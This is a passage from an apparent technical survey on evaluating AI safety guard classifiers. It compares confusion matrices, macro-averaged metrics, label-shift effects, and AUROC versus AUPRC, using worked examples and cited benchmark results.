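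Da Cruz Filho and colleagues make the boldest claim of this kind, that the definition of the harmful advice category caused their models' errors on it. Every model they tested, from 4 million to 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of about 0.20 and recall near 0.14 on this category. The models mostly labelled its prompts as safe or as illicit acts. The category covers AILuminate's specialized advice hazard (bad medical, legal or financial advice) and any other harm that takes the form of advice, such as tips on laundering money. They argue that model size isn't the cause, since a model 2,000 times larger failed in the same way. They would limit the category to AILuminate's hazard and file advice on committing an act under that act.

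Their proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks:

- The small models learned from Llama Guard 3's labels, so they would inherit its blind spots. Their failures are not independent of the teacher's.
- Llama Guard 3 labelled the training data with its own category codes, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues then translated into the seven. The broader definition therefore hardly entered the training, if at all.
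- The test labels came from other benchmarks' categories, translated in a similar way, and nobody compared the result with human judgment.

On the AILuminate prompts alone, the stronger models had an F1 between 0.29 and 0.42 for harmful advice, similar to their scores for illicit acts. Those prompts presumably contain only the narrower hazard. This is consistent with the broader definition causing the problem, but poorly translated labels from the other benchmarks could produce the same gap.

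On HINTBench, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mistook Procedural violations for Goal violations more often than the reverse. GPT-5.5 labelled 16.4% of Procedural violations as Goal, but only 3.7% of Goal violations as Procedural. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 16.9% and 3.7%, and it labelled Procedural violations as Goal more often than it labelled them correctly (12.4%). The wording of the instructions may cause this confusion, because they list "unauthorized decisions" under Goal and "missing authorization" under Procedural.

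The annotators also had a rule, which the models did not get, to choose Goal whenever both categories applied. Its absence probably doesn't explain these errors, since a model that followed the rule would choose Goal more often. Wang, Hou and colleagues trained people on the full guidelines, and those people gave the right category to about 91% of the risky steps they found, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5. Trained people can evidently apply the five categories, so the shortened instructions seem a more likely cause of the errors than the taxonomy. Some of the apparent confusion may also come from the three-step margin, which can match an answer to a neighbouring violation of a different kind.

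### Comparing pairs of classes without a threshold

A confusion matrix describes a single operating point. Hand and Till (2001), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proposed a measure for several classes that needs no threshold. It works on two classes at a time:

1. Take a random text from class *i* and another from class *j*. *A*(*i*|*j*) is the probability that the text from class *i* has the higher score for class *i*.
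2. Do the same with the scores for class *j* to get *A*(*j*|*i*), and average the two: *A*(*i*, *j*) = ½ [*A*(*i*|*j*) + *A*(*j*|*i*)].
3. Average over all pairs of the *K* classes: *M* = 2 / (*K*(*K* − 1)) · Σ *A*(*i*, *j*), summed over *i* < *j*.

Here is an example with invented scores for six texts.

| Text | True class | Benign score | Violence score | Self-harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
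| 1 | Benign | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | Benign | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Violence | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Violence | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 5 | Self-harm | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Self-harm | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

On the violence scores, both violent texts (0.70 and 0.45) outscore both self-harm texts (0.25 and 0.15), so *A*(violence|self-harm) = 4/4 = 1. On the self-harm scores, text 5 outscores both violent texts but text 6 outscores only text 3, so *A*(self-harm|violence) = 3/4. The average for violence and self-harm is 0.875. The same steps give 1 for benign and violence and 0.75 for benign and self-harm, so *M* = (0.875 + 1 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.875.

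Ranks are quicker for a large test set. *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), which describes a contest to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, uses the formula

*A*(*i*|*j*) = (*S*ᵢ − *n*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ + 1)/2) / (*n*ᵢ*n*ⱼ),

where *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the sizes of the two classes. *S*ᵢ is the sum of class *i*'s ranks after sorting both classes by their score for class *i*, lowest first. For *A*(self-harm|violence), the self-harm texts rank second and fourth of four, which gives (6 − 3) / 4 = 0.75, as before.

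With only two classes, *M* is the ordinary AUROC. Hand and Till recommend *M* for the many cases where no one knows how serious each kind of error is. On the eight datasets they tried, its results were similar, but not identical, to the share of correct labels.

Because *M* is an average, it can hide a pair of classes that the classifier separates very badly. *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) repeats this criticism from earlier work, along with another, that *M* treats every distinction between classes as equally important. In the example, *M* is 0.875 although the classifier is worst at telling self-harm from benign text, the distinction that matters most for safety. Printing the values of *A*(*i*, *j*) next to *M* reveals such problems. The classifier may miss self-harm texts if the value for benign and self-harm is low, whereas a low value for hate and violence means that it may swap those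 two labels.

The pairwise values don't replace the confusion matrix, because averaging the two directions removes the asymmetry that made the Goal and Procedural errors informative. The method also needs a score for every class, including benign, and many guard models don't output all of these scores.

### Nearly empty cells

A confusion matrix for *K* classes has *K*(*K* − 1) cells for errors, which is 12 for the invented classifier but 210 for the 15 categories of SafeAtlas-VL. The guard's 910 errors on SafeAtlas-VL average about four per cell, and its most common confusion accounts for less than 3% of them. With counts this small, a different pair could easily have been the most common by chance.

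Defenders of the matrix can reply that readers don't need to look at every cell. The table at the start of this section has three columns however many categories there are, and it still separates harmful texts given the wrong label from those not flagged at all. Developers can print a table like that and release the full matrix as a data file. The file should include counts as well as row percentages, so that readers can compute precision on the test set and see how many texts each percentage is based on.

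### Texts with several labels

The counts *c*ᵢⱼ require each text to have one true class and one predicted class. Multi-label data don't meet this requirement, and there is no standard replacement. The simplest substitute is a two-by-two table for each category, with hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. This works for any number of labels, but it holds the same information as separate recall and precision figures and doesn't show which harm the classifier mistakes for which.

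A single multi-label matrix needs a rule for pairing the labels that the classifier missed with the labels it wrongly added. One possible rule works like this:

1. Put each correctly predicted label on the diagonal.
2. If the classifier missed a label and added others, divide the missed label's count equally among the cells for the added ones.
3. If it missed a label and added none, put the count in an extra "none" column.
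4. If it added a label and missed none, put the count in an extra "none" row.

If a text contains hate and violence but the classifier predicts hate and self-harm, the confusion matrix counts hate on the diagonal and violence as mistaken for self-harm. Each harm's row then adds up to the number of its true labels, so dividing the diagonal entry by the row total still gives recall. But pairing violence with self-harm is a guess, since the classifier may have missed the one and wrongly predicted the other for unrelated reasons. If it had predicted only self-harm, both hate and violence would count as mistaken for it, and the self-harm column would count one wrong label twice.

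Some developers avoid the problem because almost none of the texts in their data have more than one label. In the commercially usable part of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' training data, only 13 of 25,997 harmful prompts had two labels, and no test prompt did. Their half-billion-parameter student accordingly never predicted two categories. Other students, which score each category independently, predicted two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. Because the test set allows only one right answer per prompt, these students get no credit for a second category that is also correct. The clean confusion matrix therefore depends on how the datasets were labelled, and real texts often fit several categories, as OpenAI's production data did.

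### Missing rows for harmless text

Many published matrices cover only harmful texts, so they cannot show false alarms. If the invented classifier flagged 30% of benign texts instead of 3%, the rows for hate, violence and self-harm would not change. The Arabic classifier's matrix has no benign class. The SafeAtlas-VL matrix leaves out examples that are clearly safe according to its labels, but includes 1,000 labelled "safe leaning disputed", which the benchmark counts as safe when it tests flagging.

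A confusion matrix can omit a large share of a model's predictions. In HINTBench, about 46% of the steps that GPT-5.5 reported as risky matched no annotated step, and the confusion matrix has no row for them.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues set aside 600 harmless prompts for this reason. Among the small models, a simple baseline that relies on counts of words and character sequences had the highest macro-F1 on the AILuminate prompts, which are all harmful (0.529, against 0.503 for the half-billion-parameter student). It also wrongly flagged 25.2% of the harmless prompts, while the student flagged 3.8%. A developer who looked only at harmful prompts might have picked the baseline. This objection applies to incomplete matrices, and a benign row answers it.

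### Choosing between two matrices

A confusion matrix does not rank systems, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The invented classifier's original version labels 150 hateful and 300 self-harm texts as benign, and the changed version labels 50 and 400 that way. Which version is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a hateful text or a self-harm text.

A deployer can settle this by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. With a penalty of 10 for each missed self-harm text, 5 for any other missed harm and 1 for each wrong harm label or false alarm, the total is 4,730 for the original and 5,230 for the changed version. The two versions tie if all missed harms carry the same penalty, and the changed version does better if missed hate carries the larger one. Someone with different priorities can redo the sum from the same matrix, an advantage over a published average. But a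 benchmark with a leaderboard has to use one set of penalties for everybody.

Developers who compare many systems tend to rely on summary metrics. da Cruz Filho and colleagues compare eight models by macro-F1 and false-positive rate but show the confusion matrix for only two. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compare their guard's category labels with GPT-5.4's by overall accuracy alone.

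## The case for a single averaged accuracy figure

A developer choosing one guard model to deploy has to rank the candidates, and a single number always gives a ranking. Several metrics often rank the candidates differently, as with the two versions of the invented classifier, so someone has to decide which errors matter more, usually after seeing the results. Announcing one metric in advance also makes it harder for a vendor to advertise whichever figure came out best.

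An average over classes also reveals failures on rare harms that can barely change overall accuracy. If a faulty update stopped the invented classifier from ever using the self-harm label, recall for self-harm would drop from 60% to zero. Macro recall would drop by 15 points, because each of the four classes contributes a quarter of the average, however few texts it has.

For one common task, a single number is close to all that anyone needs. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) is about choosing language models to judge the outputs of other models, often to estimate how frequently a model misbehaves. If a share *π* of a chatbot's outputs is harmful, a judge with recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* flags a share

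*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f* = *f* + *π*(*r* − *f*).

When two chatbots differ by two percentage points in harmful outputs, the shares a judge flags differ by two points times (*r* − *f*), where *r* is the judge's recall on harmful outputs and *f* is its false positive rate. This factor is called Youden's *J*, and with two classes it equals twice the macro recall minus 1. The judge with the highest macro recall therefore shrinks the true difference least, if its error rates are the same for both chatbots. The paper reports that choosing a judge by accuracy or F1 can result in one that distorts such differences.

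### How the averages are calculated

In the formulas below, *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of texts in the confusion matrix with true class *i* and predicted class *j*. The total of row *i* is *n*ᵢ, the total of column *i* is *m*ᵢ, the number of texts is *N* and the number of classes is *K*. Recall is *R*ᵢ = *c*ᵢᵢ/*n*ᵢ, precision is *P*ᵢ = *c*ᵢᵢ/*m*ᵢ, and their harmonic mean simplifies to F1ᵢ = 2*c*ᵢᵢ/(*n*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ). The last column gives the invented classifier's results on the balanced test set, with benign as one of the four classes.

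| Metric | Formula | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Σ *c*ᵢᵢ / *N* | 74.3% |
| Macro recall | (1/*K*) Σ *R*ᵢ | 74.3% |
| Macro precision | (1/*K*) Σ *P*ᵢ | 77.0% |
| Macro-F1, mean of the F1 scores | (1/*K*) Σ F1ᵢ | 74.0% |
| Macro-F1, F1 of the means | harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall | 75.6% |
| Weighted F1 | Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) F1ᵢ | 74.0% |

Accuracy equals macro recall here, and weighted F1 equals the first macro-F1, only because every class has 1,000 texts. The metrics in each pair differ on traffic, where 99% of the outputs are benign.

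Micro-F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the total hits, false alarms and misses across all classes. If each text has exactly one class and benign counts as a class, every error is a miss for one class and a false alarm for another, so micro-F1 equals accuracy. The two differ when micro-F1 covers only the harm categories. The invented classifier has 2,000 hits, 480 false alarms and 1,000 misses across its three harm categories, which gives a micro-F1 of 73.0%.

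Exact match, a metric for multi-label data, is the share of texts for which the classifier predicts exactly the right set of labels. If a text contains hate and violence, detecting only the hate counts as wrong, just like detecting neither.

The table has two rows for macro-F1 because researchers use the name for two metrics. One is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, and the other is the F1 calculated from mean precision and mean recall. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of the F1 scores and can be higher by up to 0.5. In one of its examples, a classifier correctly labels all 100 members of one class but only 100 of the 10,100 members of the other. Each class has an F1 of 0.02, so the mean is also 0.02. But the first class has perfect recall and the second has perfect precision, so mean recall and mean precision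 are both 0.505, and so is the F1 of the means. Random guessing would get about the same mean recall. The paper also shows that the two formulas can rank the same classifiers differently. It recommends the mean of the F1 scores, and "macro-F1" has that meaning from here on.

### Five properties of an average

People often justify macro metrics by saying that the classes are imbalanced or that all classes should count equally. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) tries to make these aims precise with five properties. His confusion matrix has predictions in the rows and true classes in the columns, so the definitions below swap his rows and columns.

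- Monotonicity: one more correctly labelled text never lowers the score, and one more error never raises it.
- Class sensitivity: the same kind of change, such as one more correct label, can affect the score differently depending on the class.
- Class decomposability: the score is an unweighted mean of one score per class, each calculated from that class's own row and column. Opitz allows other kinds of mean, such as the geometric.
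- Prevalence invariance: multiplying any row by a positive number, as label shift does, leaves the score unchanged.
- Chance correction: no classifier that guesses at random can score above a limit that depends only on the number of classes.

| Metric | Monotonic | Class-sensitive | Decomposable | Prevalence-invariant | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | No | No | No | No |
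| Macro recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Macro precision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Macro-F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 of the means | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted F1 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohen's kappa | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Cohen's kappa is (accuracy − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* is the accuracy expected if the classifier assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it does now. Kappa is 0.66 for the invented classifier. The Matthews correlation coefficient, a similar measure, has the same two properties.

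Macro recall has all five properties because each class's recall depends on a single row of the confusion matrix. Another correct label raises the recall of the text's true class (or leaves it at 100%), and an error lowers it (or leaves it at zero), so the metric is monotonic. If a small class and a large class have the same recall, one more text changes the small class's recall more, so the metric is class-sensitive. It is also a mean over classes by definition. If class *i* becomes *λ* times as common, its recall is *λc*ᵢᵢ/*λn*ᵢ, and *λ* cancels. A classifier that guesses class *i* with probability *z*ᵢ has an expected recall of *z*ᵢ for that class. These probabilities sum to 1, so its expected macro recall is 1/*K*, or 25% with four classes.

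Macro-F1 lacks prevalence invariance because F1 depends on the column total *m*ᵢ, which counts all texts labelled *i*, including those from other classes. In a small example from Opitz, a classifier correctly labels 15 of 25 texts in class *x* and 10 of 15 in class *y*. Doubling the *y* row gives 20 of 30 correct, with 10 *y* texts wrongly labelled *x* instead of 5. The classifier hasn't changed and both recalls stay the same, so macro recall remains 63.3%. But the extra false alarms lower the F1 of *x* from 66.7% to 60.0%, while the F1 of *y* rises from 57.1% to 66.7%. Macro-F1 therefore rises from 61.9% to 63.3%.

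Weighted F1 is not monotonic, meaning that it can rise when a classifier makes another error. Suppose a classifier swaps the labels of 100 hateful and 100 violent texts but labels all 10 self-harm texts correctly, for a weighted F1 of 4.8%. If it then mislabels an eleventh self-harm text as hateful, its weighted F1 rises to 5.0%, because the weight of the self-harm class grows proportionally more than its F1 falls. Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

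The five properties don't settle which metric is best. Macro recall weights every class equally, so false alarms on benign texts affect it less as the number of harm categories grows. If false alarms rise from 3% to 30% of benign texts, macro recall falls by 6.75 points for the invented classifier but by only 1.8 points for a guard with 14 harm categories. A different list of properties can also rule out every metric. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) proves that no measure can both have a constant baseline (the same expected score for random guessing whatever the class sizes) and convert linearly into a distance in the mathematical sense. Accuracy converts linearly into such a distance, the share of wrong labels, but has no constant baseline. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) also discusses structural properties, but focuses mainly on matching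 the measure to the problem.

Opitz uses a 2017 contest to show that the choice of metric can change the winner. The organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall on sorting tweets into three sentiment classes. Two tied for first place with 68.1%. The system in fifth place scored 66.9%, but it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. Its recall was also much more even, ranging from 64.0% to 69.8% across the classes, compared with 51.4% to 87.8% for one of the winners. Opitz also read the overview papers of 42 classification contests. Only 10.9% gave a sensible argument for their metric, and 23.8% gave its formula.

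### Averages in current guard evaluations

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models label text according to a written policy supplied as input. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (OpenAI, 2025) reports their multi-policy accuracy, a form of exact match. The model receives several policies at once, and its answer is correct only if its labels match the reference labels for every policy. The table compares this accuracy with F1 on two public datasets.

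| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

How good an accuracy of 46.3% is depends heavily on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't state. If errors on different policies were independent, it would mean about 86% correct labels per policy with five policies, and about 93% with ten. The figure also doesn't separate missed violations from false alarms. OpenAI describes the test inputs only as text, so they may be prompts, outputs or both.

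The larger safeguard model scores 3.1 points higher than gpt-5-thinking on multi-policy accuracy but 1.7 points lower on ToxicChat, which contains user prompts. The metric may not explain this reversal, since the texts and policies also differed. A buyer who saw only one of these results could reasonably pick either model, depending on which result it was.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) averages over categories instead. Its benchmark, GuardZoo, combines 32,460 samples from nine datasets, including prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work. About half are unsafe. The unsafe samples fall into 15 categories, and 35% belong to more than one. Three language models labelled every sample, and people decided the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed. The team also built RouteGuard, in which one model decides which of five specialised guards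 should read a text.

They calculate macro-F1 and micro-F1 over the harm categories using only samples that are truly unsafe. They do this to measure the choice of category separately from the decision between safe and unsafe, but false alarms on benign texts then have no effect. On the balanced set, the invented classifier therefore has a macro-F1 of 73.4% over its three harms whether it flags 30 benign texts or 300. If benign texts were included, the increase from 30 to 300 false alarms, spread evenly over the three labels, would lower the figure from 73.0% to 69.5%.

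This matters in GuardZoo's results. The first two guards below ran without further training on the benchmark.

| Guard | Safe/unsafe accuracy | F1 for unsafe | Macro-F1 over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.7% | 75.6% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.1% | 80.2% | 26.6% |
| RouteGuard 8B | 89.2% | 91.5% | 71.0% |

Among the untrained guards, ShieldGemma 9B has the highest macro-F1 over categories, but its safe/unsafe accuracy and F1 imply a very high rate of false alarms. If those two figures cover the same texts, the share of texts correctly flagged is F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)), which is 56.2% for ShieldGemma. Subtracting this from its accuracy leaves only 7.5% of the texts correctly passed as safe. By the same calculation, Llama Guard 2 correctly passed 37%, so at least that share of the test set was safe, and ShieldGemma must have flagged about four out of five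 safe texts. This calculation is possible because Mo and colleagues publish safe/unsafe accuracy next to the category scores.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that accuracy can stay high despite substantial missed risk when most records are safe. In Mo and colleagues' results, for example, a version of Qwen3Guard 8B fine-tuned on other data reached 81.5% accuracy on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, but its F1 for unsafe texts was 36.9%. The same arithmetic implies that it missed more than 60% of the harmful texts.

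Some researchers average over benchmarks as well. *RePolicy* (2026), which judges the records of AI agents, averages the F1 for unsafe records over six benchmarks. Each benchmark has equal weight, regardless of its size or its share of unsafe records.

### Equal averages, opposite errors

The main objection to a single figure is that very different errors can produce it. For *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, Hu (2026) took about 200 items from each of seven existing datasets, roughly half of them harmful, and asked every model whether to flag them. Only one dataset, BeaverTails, consists entirely of prompts paired with AI responses. The others contain mostly prompts, statements about groups and descriptions of actions, so the totals are weak evidence of how well the models flag AI outputs in particular.

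| Model | Accuracy | False alarms on benign items | Missed harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 0.186 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.847 | 0.057 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.272 | 0.075 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.098 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.848 | 0.077 |

The first two models are 1.7 points apart in accuracy, a gap that could easily be chance with about 1,400 items. Yet GPT-4.1-mini misses nearly three times as many harmful items as Qwen2.5-32B, while Qwen2.5-32B raises more than three times as many false alarms. Differences that large are very unlikely to be chance. (Hu ran each of these two models only once and left both out of the main ranking.)

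Macro recall doesn't distinguish the two models, because on a balanced set with two classes it is the same as accuracy. Both equal 1 − (false-alarm rate + miss rate)/2, so any two models whose error rates have the same sum get the same score. Macro-F1 differs only slightly between the two models, at 0.863 and 0.843.

A single model's errors can even shift from one kind to the other while its average accuracy stays about the same. Hu repeated part of the test with the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" swapped. On 200 prompts from the WildGuard dataset, Gemma-2-9B's false alarms fell from 25% to 6% and its misses rose from 12% to 30%, but its accuracy was about 82% both times. The swap reversed which type of error was more common in 4 of the 12 model-dataset combinations Hu tried. Error rates therefore depend on the instructions as well as the model, and a deployer who rewrites the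 instructions should measure them again.

Averaging over datasets also hides failures. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items overall, but 94% of those in BeaverTails, the dataset closest to screening AI outputs.

Summary figures for calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, have the same problem. Hu sorted the answers into ten bins by the probability the model gave its chosen answer, then averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. All six general-purpose models in this part of the study were overconfident. OLMo-2-7B had the smallest error of the five ranked models, 0.127, despite missing over half of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest, 0.368, but this combines an error of 0.030 on harmful items with 0.730 on benign ones.

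Hu reduced the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides log(*p*(flag) / *p*(do not flag)) by a constant *T*, fitted on half of the items. The best *T* ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error on the other half fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of the logarithm, so every decision stayed the same, as did accuracy, false alarms and misses.

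The confidence scores also help in choosing which items to send to a human reviewer, but a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well its scores do this. Gemma-2-9B made errors on 17.3% of all items and Qwen2.5-7B on 20.5%. When each model handled only the half on which it was most confident, both had an error rate of 8.4%. OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

Hu also tested four dedicated guards on six of the datasets, leaving out one about everyday morality because it falls outside what such guards are built to detect. The accuracy column below is calculated from the two error rates.

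| Model | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models (mean) | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.74 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.88 |
| Aegis 7B | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.80 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.73 |

All four guards raise fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models on average, but Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma miss far more harm. Hu attributes high miss rates to harms outside a guard's documented coverage. ShieldGemma's policy covers four types of harm, and the guard missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which has 14 types. On accuracy alone, ShieldGemma looks about as good as the average general-purpose model, but a developer could fix its main fault by adding policies, while the general-purpose models' main fault would need a different fix. WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage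 because their training data overlapped with the datasets of the same names.

ShieldGemma's false-alarm rate of 3.8% is also far below the roughly 80% implied by Mo and colleagues' figures. ShieldGemma checks one policy at a time, so a likely explanation is that Mo and colleagues ran it on all 15 categories, each with its own false alarms, while Hu used ShieldGemma's own four. If so, even a named guard's error rates can't be carried over from one evaluation to another unless we know which policies it checked in each.

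### Publishing the average with its parts

Defenders of the single figure can reply that it can be published alongside other metrics. Hu's table ranks the models by macro-F1 and puts false alarms and misses in the next columns, so readers can see that GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B fail in opposite ways. *TRACE* (2026) calls F1 a reliable indicator of correct safety judgments, but it also reports false-positive and false-negative rates, and it scores prompts, reasoning and final responses separately. *ExpGuard* (2026), which covers moderation in specialised domains, adds calibration error and a guard's recall when it may wrongly flag only 1% or 5% of safe items. A developer could use the average to shortlist from dozens of guards, then reject any that raise too many false alarms or miss too much harmful content.

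This answers the objection when the classifier only decides between safe and harmful, because the two error rates cover every possible mistake. With several harm categories, whether it does depends on which parts are published. Opitz suggests giving accuracy and macro recall together, adding each class's recall when there are few classes, and naming several winners when no metric has a strong case. That would still not separate the original and changed versions of the invented classifier, since every average in this section is the same for both. The parts would also have to include the share of each harm category that the classifier labels benign.

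## What happens to each metric when class frequencies change

The invented classifier's scores so far come from the balanced test set. Under label shift, moving to the traffic mix rescales each row of the confusion matrix. If *R*ᵢⱼ is the share of class *i* that the classifier labels as class *j*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of class *i* in the new mix, then *N* texts give the counts

*c*ᵢⱼ = *N* · *q*ᵢ · *R*ᵢⱼ.

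For the 100,000 outputs in traffic, the counts are:

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled hate | Labelled violence | Labelled self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 96,030 | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Hate | 90 | 420 | 78 | 12 |
| Violence | 30 | 45 | 210 | 15 |
| Self-harm | 30 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 96,180 | 1,455 | 1,288 | 1,077 |

Suppose *q*ᵢ is the frequency of class *i* and *R*ᵢⱼ is the fraction of class *i* outputs that the classifier labels as class *j*. Recall for class *i* is *R*ᵢᵢ, so it stays the same if only the class frequencies change. Accuracy is Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*R*ᵢᵢ and precision for class *j* is *q*ⱼ*R*ⱼⱼ / Σᵢ *q*ᵢ*R*ᵢⱼ, so both depend on the class frequencies.

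| Metric | Balanced set | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.3% | 96.7% |
| Macro recall | 74.3% | 74.3% |
| Macro precision | 77.0% | 37.6% |
| Macro-F1 | 74.0% | 44.0% |
| Weighted F1 | 74.0% | 97.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Self-harm recall | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Self-harm precision | 88.2% | 5.6% |
| Plain flagging, recall | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| Plain flagging, false-positive rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
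| Plain flagging, precision | 98.8% | 22.3% |

Accuracy is the average of the four recalls, weighted by the class mix. It rises because the benign class, which has the highest recall, goes from 25% to 99% of the mix. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) point out in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that accuracy under label shift can never fall below the lowest recall, here 60%. By the same reasoning, it can never exceed the highest, 97%. A program that labels everything benign would beat the classifier on traffic, with an accuracy of 99.0% and a weighted F1 of 98.5%, but its macro recall would be 25%.

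Precision for self-harm collapses because 990 benign texts now carry the label, compared with 60 real cases. With recall *r*, one-versus-rest false-positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*, the ratio of correct to wrong flags is

(*π* / (1 − *π*)) · (*r* / *f*).

On the balanced set this gives 7.5 correct flags for each wrong one, but in traffic there are 17 wrong flags for each correct one. For half of the self-harm flags in traffic to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.06%. Macro precision, the average over classes, can also change: Opitz shows that a change in class frequencies can shift it by almost 1 − 1/*K*, or 75 percentage points with four classes.

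A classifier's macro recall doesn't change with class frequencies, but an estimate of it from real traffic can be very noisy. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten self-harm texts, and recall measured on ten texts has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. A test set with many examples of each harm therefore gives a better estimate, even if its mix of classes is unrealistic.

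### Why one-versus-rest scores move

Recall for plain flagging rises from 81.7% on the balanced set to 85.0% in traffic, even though the classifier flags the same share of each harm in both. It changes because a rate that pools several classes depends on their proportions. Self-harm, which the classifier misses most often, makes up a third of the harmful texts in the balanced set but only a tenth in traffic.

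One-versus-rest false-positive rates also depend on class frequencies, because they average over benign texts and the other harms. In traffic, benign texts are 99.1% of the negatives, so the rate falls from 2.7% to 1.0% for self-harm, from 5.3% to 1.0% for hate, and from 8.0% to 1.1% for violence, even though the detectors are unchanged.

When harmful texts are rare in the traffic, one-versus-rest scoring is nearly the same as one-versus-benign scoring. One-versus-benign scoring leaves out the hardest negatives, which are texts from other harm categories, but this matters much less in such traffic than in a test set full of harmful texts.

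AUROC follows the same rule, because the random negative in each comparison can come from any of these classes. If *w*ₖ is the share of class *k* among the negatives and *A*ₖ is the AUROC of the self-harm score against class *k* alone, then

AUROC against the rest = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *A*ₖ.

Here are two detectors with invented values:

| AUROC of the self-harm score | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
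| Against benign | 0.980 | 0.950 |
| Against hate | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| Against violence | 0.800 | 0.920 |
| Against the rest, balanced set | 0.893 | 0.933 |
| Against the rest, traffic | 0.979 | 0.950 |

Detector 2 scores higher on the balanced set, and detector 1 scores higher in traffic. Under label shift, class frequencies don't affect AUROC when there are two classes. With several classes, AUROC is unaffected only if the proportions among the negatives stay the same. Developers could avoid the ambiguity by publishing the separate values *A*ₖ, from which a deployer can compute the average for any mix. Hand and Till build their *M* from these one-directional values, so *M* doesn't change under label shift either.

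### AUPRC or AUROC for rare harms

AUPRC depends on prevalence even when there are only two classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the two areas in a form that makes the difference visible. Let *t* be the score of a random positive, FPR(*t*) the share of negatives that score above *t*, and *F*(*t*) the share of all texts that do. E denotes the average over positives. Then

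AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(*t*)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) · E[FPR(*t*) / *F*(*t*)].

For a random ranking, the ratio in the second formula is 1, so AUPRC equals *π*. This makes AUPRC values hard to compare between harms that differ in frequency. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.943 for self-harm and 0.933 for criminal planning, but self-harm made up about 0.7% of the responses in that dataset and criminal planning about 31%. If the test portion had the same mix, a random ranking would have scored about 0.007 for self-harm and 0.31 for criminal planning.

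The earlier ranking of eight texts also shows that AUPRC depends on prevalence. Suppose we replace each of its five negatives with ten copies that have the same score. AUROC stays at 0.80. Precision stays at 1 at the first self-harm text but falls from 2/3 to 1/6 at the second and from 3/5 to 3/23 at the third, so AUPRC falls from 0.76 to 0.43.

Many researchers see this as a reason to prefer AUPRC for rare classes. They argue that AUROC can be high even when most flags are wrong. Detector 1 above has an AUROC of 0.979 in traffic. That score is compatible with a threshold that has 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would produce 17 wrong flags for every correct one. AUPRC would be low because it takes the number of wrong flags into account.

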